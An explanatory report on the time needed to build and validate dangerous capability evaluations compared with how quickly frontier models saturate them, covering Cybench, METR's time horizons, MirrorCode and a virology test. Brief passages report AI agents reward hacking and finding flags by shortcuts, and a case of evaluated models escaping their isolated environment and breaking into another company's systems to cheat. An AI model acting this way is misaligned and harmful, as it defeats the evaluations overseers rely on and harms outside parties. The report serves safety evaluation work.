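# Development time of dangerous capability evaluations compared with the pace of frontier AI releases

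## What a dangerous capability evaluation involves and which times are compared

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm. They usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and AI research done without human involvement, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive the people overseeing it. The tests matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

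Dangerous capability evaluations differ from alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intended. An obedient model that helps a criminal is dangerous without being misaligned. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, adds that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens a constraint that currently holds back a particular person or group. A novice who learns about uranium enrichment from a model still can't enrich uranium without centrifuges.

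Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their own models. Governments have also set up testing institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to leading models before release and had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. Independent groups such as Apollo Research and METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) run tests too. METR is a non-profit best known for measuring how long a task AI models can handle. University researchers also build tests that all of these organisations can use.

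### How one test comes about

Work on an evaluation normally starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause what harm and by which steps. Developers write it with specialists, who look for the points where would-be attackers now get stuck. A scenario for a cyber test might describe a criminal with little training trying to break into a company's badly secured web server.

The evaluators then need a task that stands in for part of the scenario. For *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford team saved time on this step by collecting 40 puzzles from capture-the-flag competitions, where teams of security specialists break into deliberately flawed systems to find a secret string, the "flag". One of the puzzles, MOTP (for "multiple one-time password"), fits the scenario of the criminal and the web server well enough. The model receives the source code of a small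 website and network access to a live copy of it. The code for the login page reveals a username and password, both "admin". The site then asks for one-time codes, but it checks them with a loose comparison, so it accepts "true" in place of a code. A model that spots both faults can log in and read the flag.

A program awards 1 for the right flag and 0 for anything else. Because most models of 2024 scored 0 on most of the puzzles, Zhang and colleagues also split tasks into smaller questions. The questions for MOTP begin with the file that holds the password and end with the flag. In one run GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, got four of the five right. Partial credit helps to tell weak models apart, but not strong ones. Outside computing, few dangerous skills can be tested with answers that a program can check so easily.

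A score is easier to interpret alongside a human baseline, a measurement of how people do on the same task. The baseline for MOTP is uncertain because the competition kept no automatic record of solving times. The organisers announced that four teams had solved the puzzle 4 hours and 52 minutes after the start, but they had released a second batch of puzzles four hours in and had rated this one easy. Zhang and colleagues therefore assumed that it belonged to the second batch and put the human time at 52 minutes. If it was in the first batch, the true time is more than five times as long. For most of its tasks, METR avoids having to infer times this way by paying professionals to attempt them and timing them.

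Validation checks that a task works and measures what it is meant to measure. Each Cybench task includes a script that solves it, and the team reruns the script automatically to confirm that the flag can still be obtained. Ways to get the flag without solving the intended problem are harder to find. In early runs, one agent (a model that acts through tools, here a command line) got into the server with a single command because the team had put both in the same environment. Another agent found the flag in cached data. Zhang and colleagues discovered these flaws by reading through the runs. A much more serious failure of this kind came to light in July 2026, when, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them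 cheat on the test.

Once the test is ready, evaluators try to get the model to show its full ability, which they call elicitation. They choose prompts, tools and the surrounding software, or scaffold, and they may use a version of the model that refuses fewer requests. These choices affect the result, and Zhang and colleagues found no setup that was best for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. When they replaced one-off commands with a continuous terminal session, the share of tasks solved rose from 17.5% to 20% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell from 17.5% to 10% for GPT-4o.

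Running an evaluation takes staff time even after it has been built. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff tune the setup on a small set of practice tasks, then launch six attempts at each task in a larger set, about a thousand attempts in all. Infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where a model gets the score without doing the work. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but METR expects the whole process to take at least one to two weeks.

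The last step is interpreting the result. Solving MOTP is by itself weak evidence that a model could help a criminal attack a web server, because nobody was defending the server in the challenge. Evaluators need a reference point, and the Frontier Model Forum describes several. The cheapest is an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A stronger one is the performance of human experts on a skill that attackers lack. The most direct, and by far the most expensive, is an experiment in which novices work through a simulated attack with and without the model.

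Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) notes that evaluators have no principled way to state how hard they tried to elicit a capability, and within days of a release, users often find abilities or jailbreaks that the developer missed. To conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability with enough confidence to base a decision on it (a "rule-out"), evaluators therefore need much more than a short list of failed attempts.

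### The times

Evaluators seldom rely on one task. They assemble a test suite, a fixed collection of tasks with scoring rules that they can give to many models. These are the quantities that decide whether a suite arrives in time and stays informative:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Build time | Calendar time from the decision to make a test until the validated test is ready for use |
| Run time | Calendar time from access to a model until there is a result the evaluator stands behind |
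| Release interval | Time between one frontier model and the next, from one developer or from all of them |
| Ceiling | The capability level above which a suite gives no reliable measurement |
| Headroom | The distance between the best current model and the ceiling |
| Saturation | The state in which top models score near the ceiling and the test no longer tells them apart |
| Useful life | Time between a suite's completion and its saturation |

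When Cybench came out in August 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of its tasks without hints. In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on 35 of the 40 tasks, and the model solved every one on all ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that the suite was no longer informative enough about frontier models. Cybench was therefore useful for at most 20 months, since models may have saturated it before anyone reported it.

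Early comparisons of Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 relied on many tests where scores were close to the maximum. Epoch AI found that this helped to hide how much better the April version of Mythos Preview was at developing exploits.

### The time horizon

Percentage scores from different suites are hard to compare, because 60% on easy tasks may indicate less ability than 20% on hard ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) proposed a common scale based on how long a task takes a skilled human. Its tasks range from a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script to jobs of eight hours or more, such as making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

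An invented example shows the calculation. A model attempts thirty tasks. Ten of them take an expert 15 minutes, ten take an hour and ten take four hours. The model solves eight of the short tasks, five of the middling ones and two of the long ones. Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve to results like these, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the 50% time horizon and β a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Here the best fit is h = 1 hour and β = 1. At 15 minutes the formula gives 1 / (1 + ¼), or 80%; at four hours it gives 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. The model's 50% horizon is therefore one hour and its 80% horizon only 15 minutes. Real models show a similar drop: Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

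The curve also shows why baselines matter. This imaginary model should solve MOTP 54% of the time if the task's baseline is 52 minutes, but 17% of the time if it is 4 hours and 52 minutes.

If a better model solves all thirty tasks, the suite has hit its ceiling. The curve has to drop to 50% somewhere beyond four hours, but the data don't show where, and a horizon of two days fits about as well as one of two weeks. Something close to this happened at AISI, whose longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved all six tasks rated at eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI could still estimate a horizon, with a very uncertain upper bound, only because it limits how much text a model may process per task, which lowers scores. METR has warned since May 2026 that its own measurements above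 16 hours are unreliable.

Headroom on this scale is naturally measured in doublings of the time horizon. If a suite measures reliably up to 16 hours and the best model has a horizon of four hours, two doublings remain. Multiplying the remaining doublings by the doubling time, which is how long the best model's horizon takes to double, gives the headroom in months.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chances can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but when METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always solved about a third of them and never solved another third. The human times are for capable professionals new to the project. On a set of METR's own software problems,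 outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The figures cover software, machine learning and security work, so they cannot be assumed to apply to biology.

### Three questions that need separate answers

People who say that testing cannot keep up may mean any of three things.

People who say evaluations can't keep pace with releases may mean that there is too little time to run existing tests on a new model. This compares the time the tests take to run with the interval between releases, or with the shorter window between finishing a model and launching it. A new version of a model can require another round of testing even without a release. After its first round of testing Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which became the first model to complete the second of AISI's two simulated network attacks.

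They may mean that new tests are not ready before the old ones saturate. This compares how long a test takes to build with how long it stays useful, so running tests faster does not help. A developer that can run Cybench in an afternoon still learns almost nothing about a model that solves every task in it.

The claim that evaluations lag behind releases can also mean that the available tests miss the dangers that matter. In 2024, Apollo Research called the shortfall in the number and quality of tests the "evals gap". It reported broad agreement among developers, institutes and academics that existing tests could only spot-check each area of risk. In biology, even a hard, recent test can miss the relevant danger. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the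 internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that using models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. Harder questions about written protocols would keep the first kind of test useful for longer, but they still wouldn't measure whether people can do the laboratory work. Comparing calendar times can't show whether tests cover the right dangers, though long build times make good coverage harder to achieve.

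These concerns have practical consequences because both company safety policies and the law rely on evaluation results. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks that name capabilities too dangerous to release without sufficient safeguards, such as substantially helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The Frontier Model Forum explains that evaluations inform whether a model has reached such a threshold. Under some frameworks, a positive finding triggers a set list of safeguards; under others, it leads to a second assessment of the remaining risk. Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which are to be judged with technical tools that include benchmarks.

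If an evaluation misses a dangerous capability, the model may go on the market without the protections its developer promised. A false alarm can delay the developer by months and cost it a good deal of money. Apollo Research expected companies and governments to make these decisions with whatever tests they had at the time rather than wait for better ones.

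## How much lead time a test needs to stay useful

Apollo Research predicted in 2024 that the evals gap would widen unless governments, funders and developers put more effort into building tests. Apollo argued that as models improve, they need more tests, the tests have to be more complex, and more depends on the results.

GPT-4 can do many more things than GPT-2, so evaluators have more to check. But once a model can break into a well-defended network, for example, they no longer need to test it on a badly defended one. The number of tests therefore need not grow as fast as the number of things models can do. It still grows, because to rule out serious harm, evaluators have to check every route to it that a new ability might open.

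The point about complexity is stronger. Evaluators could once cover most of the relevant behaviour of language models with written questions and answers. An agent that uses tools needs a working environment, and each task takes much more effort to devise, build and run. Apollo wrote that one good suite can occupy a small research team full time for several months. Running the tests is often about a tenth of the total effort, so Apollo asked funders to pay for building tests as well as running them.

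Few results in 2024 had expensive consequences. OpenAI rated o1-preview "medium" for weapons and persuasion risks, but its policy allowed it to release models rated medium or lower. Apollo expected developers to question tests whose results would delay a product for months, and thought some might even go to court over them. Tests that have to withstand this scrutiny need more careful validation, which takes more time.

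Apollo gave good reasons to expect longer build times, but it did not estimate how fast any of these trends is moving. It also builds evaluations and would gain from more funding for them. Whether tests fall behind also depends on how far models advance while the tests are being built. Apollo believed that more resources, people and time could close the gap, though time is the hardest of these to get more of.

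### The gap between a warning and the danger

Safety plans usually rely on precursors, lesser abilities that developers expect a model to show before dangerous ones. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a back door in it. If a test detects the precursor, the developer is supposed to stop until it has suitable precautions in place.

This plan assumes that enough time and computing power separate the precursor from the dangerous ability. Evaluators must also test often enough to notice the precursor in time. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody can robustly justify assuming such a gap, because no method predicts whether there will be one or how large it will be. Two abilities that depend on the same underlying factor might appear together. A model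 might also go from having few of the precursors to having all of them after a small increase in scale.

Suppose a developer starts preparing stronger safeguards when a model's time horizon reaches 8 hours, and the danger begins at 64 hours, three doublings later. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the developer has almost 11 months. But if it tests only every three months, a model could pass 8 hours just after one test, and the developer would find out with less than eight months left. If a single new model raises the horizon from 6 hours to 70, the developer gets no warning.

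Barnett and Thiergart want regulation that would stop development when a developer can't justify assumptions like this one. They make a good case that nobody can guarantee a warning, but this doesn't show that warnings will usually be short. Time horizons have grown fairly regularly since 2019, which is a reason to expect some notice, at least for software skills.

### How long a new suite lasts

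A similar calculation gives the useful life of a new suite. It is a simplified illustration rather than a published forecast. Let h be the best model's time horizon when work on the suite begins, C the suite's ceiling, T the doubling time and D the build time. If progress is smooth, the headroom in months is the number of doublings left, log2(C/h), multiplied by the doubling time:

time to ceiling = T × log2(C/h)

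The team spends the first D months of that time building, so

useful life = T × log2(C/h) − D

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon measured on METR's suite, about 5 hours, and METR considers the suite's measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. The ratio of ceiling to horizon, C/h, is 3.2, or 1.68 doublings, so at that rate models would reach the ceiling after about 7.2 months. A team that took six months to build such a suite would get little more than a month of use from it.

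*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, models reach a test's 16-hour ceiling after six months, just as the team finishes building the test.

The table shows how much depends on the doubling time. It assumes a starting horizon of five hours and a six-month build. The seven-month figure is METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025.

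| Doubling time | Months until models reach 16 hours | Useful life of a 16-hour suite | Ceiling needed for a year of use | Yearly growth in the ceiling needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11.7 | 5.7 months | 30 hours | 3.3 times |
| 4.3 months | 7.2 | 1.2 months | 91 hours | 6.9 times |
| 3.6 months | 6.0 | None | 160 hours | 10 times |

A test that takes six months to build and should then stay useful for a year needs a ceiling that models won't reach for 18 months. With a 3.6-month doubling time, that is five doublings, so the ceiling must be 32 times the starting horizon. If the starting horizon is 5 hours, the ceiling is 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time work for a person on a single task. But 5 hours is already out of date, since Faisal reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one working week. Starting from 40 hours, the same margin requires tasks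 of 1,280 hours, or 32 working weeks.

Some tasks must be even longer. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR's estimates become vague once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, even if it can't yet solve all of them.

The starting horizon is also hard to measure. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, that puts the 16-hour ceiling from 1.7 to 10.7 months away.

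Doubling times are more certain than horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons shifted by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when the human times had a systematic error as large as the spread between people. An error that affected every task equally would change h and C by the same factor and leave the useful life unchanged. But evaluators may derive h from tasks that people have been timed on, and C from guesses about longer tasks. If they overestimate C by a factor of 2.3, the suite's useful life will be 1.2 doublings shorter than they expect, or more than four months at the faster pace.

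Each doubling of task length is not necessarily an equal step in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Models therefore get from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's estimate of growth since 2023 starts with versions of GPT-4 that had horizons of under four minutes, so it includes this easier range and could overstate the pace on longer tasks. However, the November figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown.

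### Throughput and latency

Longer tasks take more work to calibrate. If a suite keeps the same number of tasks near its ceiling, and the same number of people attempt each one, baseline hours have to grow as fast as the ceiling, which is about tenfold a year at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Ten 160-hour tasks, each attempted by three people, take 4,800 hours, more than two years of one person's working time. A year later, a suite with the same margin would need about 48,000 hours. The real figure would be higher, because METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts, and failed attempts also take time.

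METR already estimates, rather than measures, how long humans take on most of its longest tasks. When it enlarged its suite in January 2026, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with measured human times fell from six to five. Estimating saves a great deal of time but leaves the suite's ceiling less certain.

Hiring increases throughput, the amount of work a team completes in a month, but it may not reduce latency, the time a single piece of work takes from start to finish. Thirty contractors can make all 30 attempts at the 160-hour tasks at once and finish in four weeks, and 300 contractors would take just as long.

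Evaluators can't speed up the human baseline for a long task by dividing the task among several people, because METR counts a task as long only if it doesn't split easily into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems, for example, don't qualify. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. This dependence on earlier steps makes the tasks informative about advanced models, but it also makes their baselines slow.

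With 1,280-hour tasks, the baselines alone would take 32 weeks, longer than the whole six-month build in the example. This limits how far it pays to raise the ceiling. Each doubling of C postpones saturation by T months, but it also doubles the wait for baselines. If people work 160 hours a month, the time left after the baselines is

T × log2(C/h) − C/160

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, this is greatest when C is about 830 hours. Tasks longer than that add more baseline time than headroom. Models that start at 40 hours reach an 830-hour ceiling in 15.8 months, and the baselines take 5.2 of those months. That leaves 10.6 months even if the rest of the build takes no time, so a suite with fully measured baselines can't provide a year of use. Evaluators who want a full year have to estimate at least some of the human times or find another way to establish how hard the tasks are.

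### When progress jumps

The formula assumes smooth progress, but each new model raises the best horizon in a single step. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the horizon would have risen from 5 hours to 7.5 over that period, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts it at about 12 hours. At that doubling time, reaching 12 hours would have taken more than five months.

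A team that began work when Opus 4.5 came out would have expected models to reach 16 hours in 7.2 months. After Opus 4.6, the same trend left less than two months, for a total of a little over four months from the start of work, so a test that took six months to build would have been finished too late. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, less than five months after it first listed Opus 4.5.

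It is hard to be sure this was a jump. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes 7.5. Cotra, who works at METR, also did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and often relied on guessed times for them. When a model nears the limit of what a test can measure, evaluators can't easily distinguish a jump from noise, so they don't know how urgently they need a replacement test.

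Forecasts are an uncertain guide to how high a test's ceiling should be. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon of any model at the end of the year was 24 hours. By November, according to Faisal, the best models had already reached about a working week.

Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, thinks that capabilities make a big jump every 18 months or so. Burnham's examples include reasoning models and, more recently, coding agents that work well. As an extreme case, suppose that models don't improve between jumps and that each jump saturates every existing suite. A six-month build started at a random time then has a one-in-three chance of being obsolete before it is finished. The remaining suites stay useful for six months on average, and for up to a year. Under those conditions, lucky timing affects how long a suite stays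 useful more than any doubling time does.

### Replies from two test builders

Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, a senior research engineer who develops tests, discussed the future of testing on an Epoch AI podcast in 2026. Adamczewski agreed that tests become more expensive as models improve, but expected them to become more valuable too, because people would pay a large premium for a test that still worked if models had saturated every other one. Burnham suggested thinking of the testing budget as a percentage of AI companies' revenue.

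The cost looks manageable as a share of revenue. If a developer spends 0.01% of its revenue on human baselines, and baseline costs grow tenfold a year while revenue triples, the share is still only about 1.2% after four years. More spending can also produce harder tests. Burnham's example is GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that many experts reviewed. It came out in late 2023, and Burnham estimates that it stayed useful for about two years.

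It is less clear whether anyone will pay. Apollo Research observed that most testing depends on voluntary commitments, which give companies little incentive to buy or build tests. Money also can't remove every delay, since one person can't finish a 160-hour task in a week.

Adamczewski suggested reducing calendar time by doing as much as possible in parallel. As the main experienced engineer on MirrorCode, a test of long programming tasks, Adamczewski thought that three engineers would have sped it up a lot, but was less sure that a team of 20 would gain as much by growing to 50 or 100. Burnham described a bottleneck in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved maths problems. Many mathematicians can contribute at the same time, but Burnham reviews every problem.

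If teams can share half of a six-month build but must do the other three months of work in sequence, three teams can finish in four months, and no number of teams can finish in less than three. With a 16-hour ceiling and a doubling time of 3.6 months, three teams would extend the test's useful life from zero to two months, and more teams could extend it to three at most.

That is a modest gain compared with what harder tasks can provide. Raising the ceiling from 16 hours to 51 hours adds as much useful life as cutting the build time from six months to zero. Adamczewski also expects AI to speed up the sequential work, but AI can't shorten a baseline meant to record how long people take without it.

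Burnham advises teams to start small by giving a coding agent one sample task and seeing how far it gets. They can then publish a few tasks from the hard end of the planned suite as a "trial balloon", and move to another project if models solve them. Burnham concedes that some risk remains when a team needs six months of infrastructure work before it can try even one task.

In the worked example, running a pilot helps more than adding teams. A pilot that takes a month to build has about five months of use before models reach 16 hours, compared with none for the full suite. It also keeps a team from spending months on tasks that models can already do.

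A pilot can quickly reveal that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is too small to rule one out. If a model fails all ten tasks in a pilot, and those tasks are a fair sample of the skill, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. If it fails all 100 tasks in a larger test, the limit falls to 3%. Evaluators may have to keep pilots that test weapons skills private, to avoid giving attackers ideas.

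Burnham sees value even in a test that models saturate on the day it comes out, because people then know what the models can do. This is a fair objection to judging dangerous capability evaluations only by how long they stay useful. A suite that tracks progress needs room for scores to keep rising, but a safety policy may only require evaluators to find out whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. A test for that purpose has to be ready before the first model reaches the threshold.

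If the line is at 40 hours and the best model starts at 5, evaluators have 10.8 months before models reach the line at the faster doubling time. A test that takes six months to build would be ready almost five months before then, and it doesn't matter much if models saturate it soon after they cross the line. If the test is finished after models cross the line, a perfect score can still prompt the developer to add safeguards, though perhaps to a model that customers are already using. But evaluators can't use that score to rule out the dangerous capability or to measure how far past the line the model is.

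## How long tests take to design and validate

Few evaluators say when they started work on a test, so outsiders have to infer many build times from the dates of conferences, papers and interviews. Apollo Research says that a suite takes a small team several months and that running the tests is about a tenth of the total effort. By that estimate, three people who spend four months building a suite (12 person-months) would need a little over one more person-month to run it.

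The records of individual tests suggest that this is about right for a suite that reuses existing material and checks answers with a program. Tests that depend on recruiting skilled people have taken longer, in one case more than a year.

### METR's human baselines

METR's time-horizon suite has the most detailed record. The first version, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a METR collection of 189 tasks according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that each take an expert about eight hours. The other 66 take people a few seconds.

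Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total, or about 16 months of full-time work for one person. Nearly all of that time went into 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, at an average of about four and a half hours per attempt.

Organising the attempts probably took longer than the attempts themselves. Thomas Kwa has said that METR spent several researcher-years on these baselines. The set was still incomplete, so METR used researchers' guesses for 21 tasks. METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and had them work in the same software environment as the AI agents. It recorded their screens and audio to check for cheating and threw out attempts that broke the rules, for example by using banned AI tools.

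Many attempts also failed. Of about 460 attempts at the HCAST tasks, 286 produced a usable time, and on the longer tasks the success rate was often below half. This was partly because METR paid bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing faster than other people, so a contractor who was stuck could often earn more by giving up and starting another task. METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, but when Kwa and colleagues calculated the contractors' time horizon in the same way as for models, it was only about an hour and a half, which they consider artificially low.

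In episode 47 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, David Rein, who led the work on HCAST, recalled that its baselines had cost somewhere between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Creating the tasks was the most expensive and difficult part. Rein expected baselines to become the larger cost as tasks grow to take weeks or months, because long tasks need more specialised people, who charge more and fail more often.

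One outside contributor, who made a task of about 20 hours for METR, disagrees that long tasks are hard to create. The contributor says that writing the task took less than 20 hours, and that most of the effort went into meeting METR's required format and finding and managing someone to try the task. The fee was a couple of thousand dollars, and the contributor thought many people would do such work for that amount.

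One contributor's experience is good evidence that METR could get more long tasks written, though it is a single case and the contributor had made similar puzzles as a hobby for about five years. It is weaker evidence that METR could get those tasks validated. If half of all attempts fail, timing three successful completions of a 20-hour task requires about six attempts, or up to 120 hours of skilled work. The contributor also reports that most of the effort went into formatting and testing.

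### Repairs to METR's suite

METR released a larger version of its task suite in January 2026, ten months after the first. It added 73 HCAST tasks that had since passed METR's quality checks. HCAST had 92 tasks that the first version didn't use, so METR had probably written many of the added tasks long before. Checking them may have taken more of the ten months than writing them did.

METR also removed 15 of the 170 original tasks it was already using and updated another 53, which together make up 40% of the set. Thirteen of the updates changed only the estimate of how long the task takes a human. Among the other changes, the most common problems were confusing instructions, scoring errors, and openings for reward hacking. METR had already published results from these tasks, so March 2025 is a generous date for the end of validation.

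At the same time, METR moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, built in 2023, to Inspect, which AISI develops. To check whether the move had changed the results, METR had to run five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, but the differences were small enough that METR attributed most of the change in its estimates to the tasks and to chance.

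METR so far has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its new suite. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* counts 96 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks with measured times in the suite, none longer than 18.5 hours.

Adding more long tasks nevertheless made the measurements more precise. The upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate in the old suite to 2.3 times in the new one. But METR calculates these limits by resampling tasks and runs, which doesn't account for errors in the guessed times, so the intervals understate the real uncertainty.

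### MirrorCode

METR also funded a new suite of much longer tasks, which it developed with Epoch AI. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. One of the 25 programs is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The model gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of gotree that it can run. To pass, its version must give exactly the same output as the original on every test, and each program has hundreds or thousands of tests.

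This design avoids some of the slowest work in building a suite. The original program supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to write a marking scheme, and its existence shows that the task is possible. Builders can also make the suite harder by choosing larger programs. Adamczewski told Epoch AI that the same setup could in principle use anything from ten-line utilities to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. The largest programs in the suite have somewhere between 60,000 and 100,000 lines.

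The team still had to stop models from cheating. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests, because a model that could see them all might store the answers in a table. It scores the finished code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program. It also told agents to cheat if they could, and none succeeded against the final version. Memorisation was harder to rule out, since the programs are open source and models have probably seen some of their code in training. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that did, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the results.

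MirrorCode has three authors. Four other people contributed programs, and one more helped with the infrastructure. Adamczewski said that a shortage of engineers slowed both work on the infrastructure and the addition of programs.

*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced preliminary results on 10 April 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) announced the full launch on 26 June, 11 weeks later. It's unclear when the project began. By April, Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a program of 16,000 lines. Adamczewski had planned a very hard test, but models could do many of the tasks from the project's early phase before the suite came out.

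At the launch, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%. Clark reports in *Import AI 466* that models had rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once and had come within 1% on four more. The best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Epoch AI's leaderboard now leaves out the ten smallest programs.

MirrorCode was therefore partly saturated when it was released, but its builders can extend it more easily than METR can extend a suite of hand-written tasks. Larger programs take longer to try out, though. One run on one of the largest took 19 days and cost $2,600, so a team that finds a flaw at the end of such a run may lose almost three weeks. Running costs may also now exceed Apollo's estimate of a tenth. The leaderboard requires 90 runs for each model, which would cost about $23,000 at the $251 per run that Opus 4.7 used on gotree.

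The other weakness is that nobody timed people on these tasks. Epoch AI believes gotree would take an engineer without AI between two and 17 weeks. The top of that range is about three doublings above the bottom, which is 11 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. MirrorCode can show that one model is better than another, but it can't place either precisely on METR's scale. METR also found its tasks less representative of the existing suite than it had hoped.

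### Questions from virologists

The hard part of writing the Virology Capabilities Test was finding people who knew enough to do it. The non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety wanted questions about problems that come up in real laboratories. For each question, the test-taker reads a description of an experiment, often with a photograph, and has to say what went wrong or what to do next.

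SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the team emailed virologists but got much more interest by talking to dozens of them at the American Society for Virology's 43rd annual meeting. The 68 experts who took part wrote more than 500 questions. (AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives 57 experts, perhaps because it counts contributors differently.) Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and the team removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322. Virologists then answered questions in their own specialities to provide a human baseline.

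SecureBio gives no start date for its biology test. The conference was in June 2024 and the results came out in April 2025, which implies that the test took at least ten months to build. METR (2026) estimates that it cost about $400,000, or roughly $1,200 for each question kept, and that LAB-Bench, another biology test, cost $2.9 million.

The virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own fields, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on the whole test. The team also tested older models and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, four months before the conference, had already beaten the median expert. The test came out 14 months after that release, too late to serve as a warning that models had overtaken the typical virologist, though it still left plenty of room for higher scores.

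A successor test may be harder to validate. SecureBio noticed several questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key. If models know more than the individual experts who check the answers, evaluators need some other way to decide which answer is right, such as an experiment. Running an experiment would take much longer than peer review.

### Hacking tests

Cybench shows how quickly researchers can build an evaluation when someone else has already written the tasks and, in effect, timed people on them. Its puzzles came from four competitions, and Zhang and colleagues used the time the first team took to solve each puzzle as the human baseline. These times ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. One of the competitions took place in March 2024 and the paper appeared in August, so the researchers prepared that competition's puzzles in about five months at most. They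 may have started on the older puzzles earlier.

Even borrowed tasks needed a lot of work. Many competition puzzles no longer run, because they depend on several servers and many files. The team wrote solution scripts, smaller questions, and an automatic check that each puzzle's servers were working. The paper has 27 authors, but it isn't clear how much time each spent on it. The inherited baselines were also less reliable than METR's, as the uncertain time for MOTP showed.

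Competitions offer fewer ready-made tasks at the level evaluators now need. *The Last Ones*, one of AISI's simulated attacks, has 32 steps across a company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how the attacker has to explore the network, steal credentials, move between machines and extract data from a protected database. Builders can't check each step separately, because a fault in an early step can block all the later ones.

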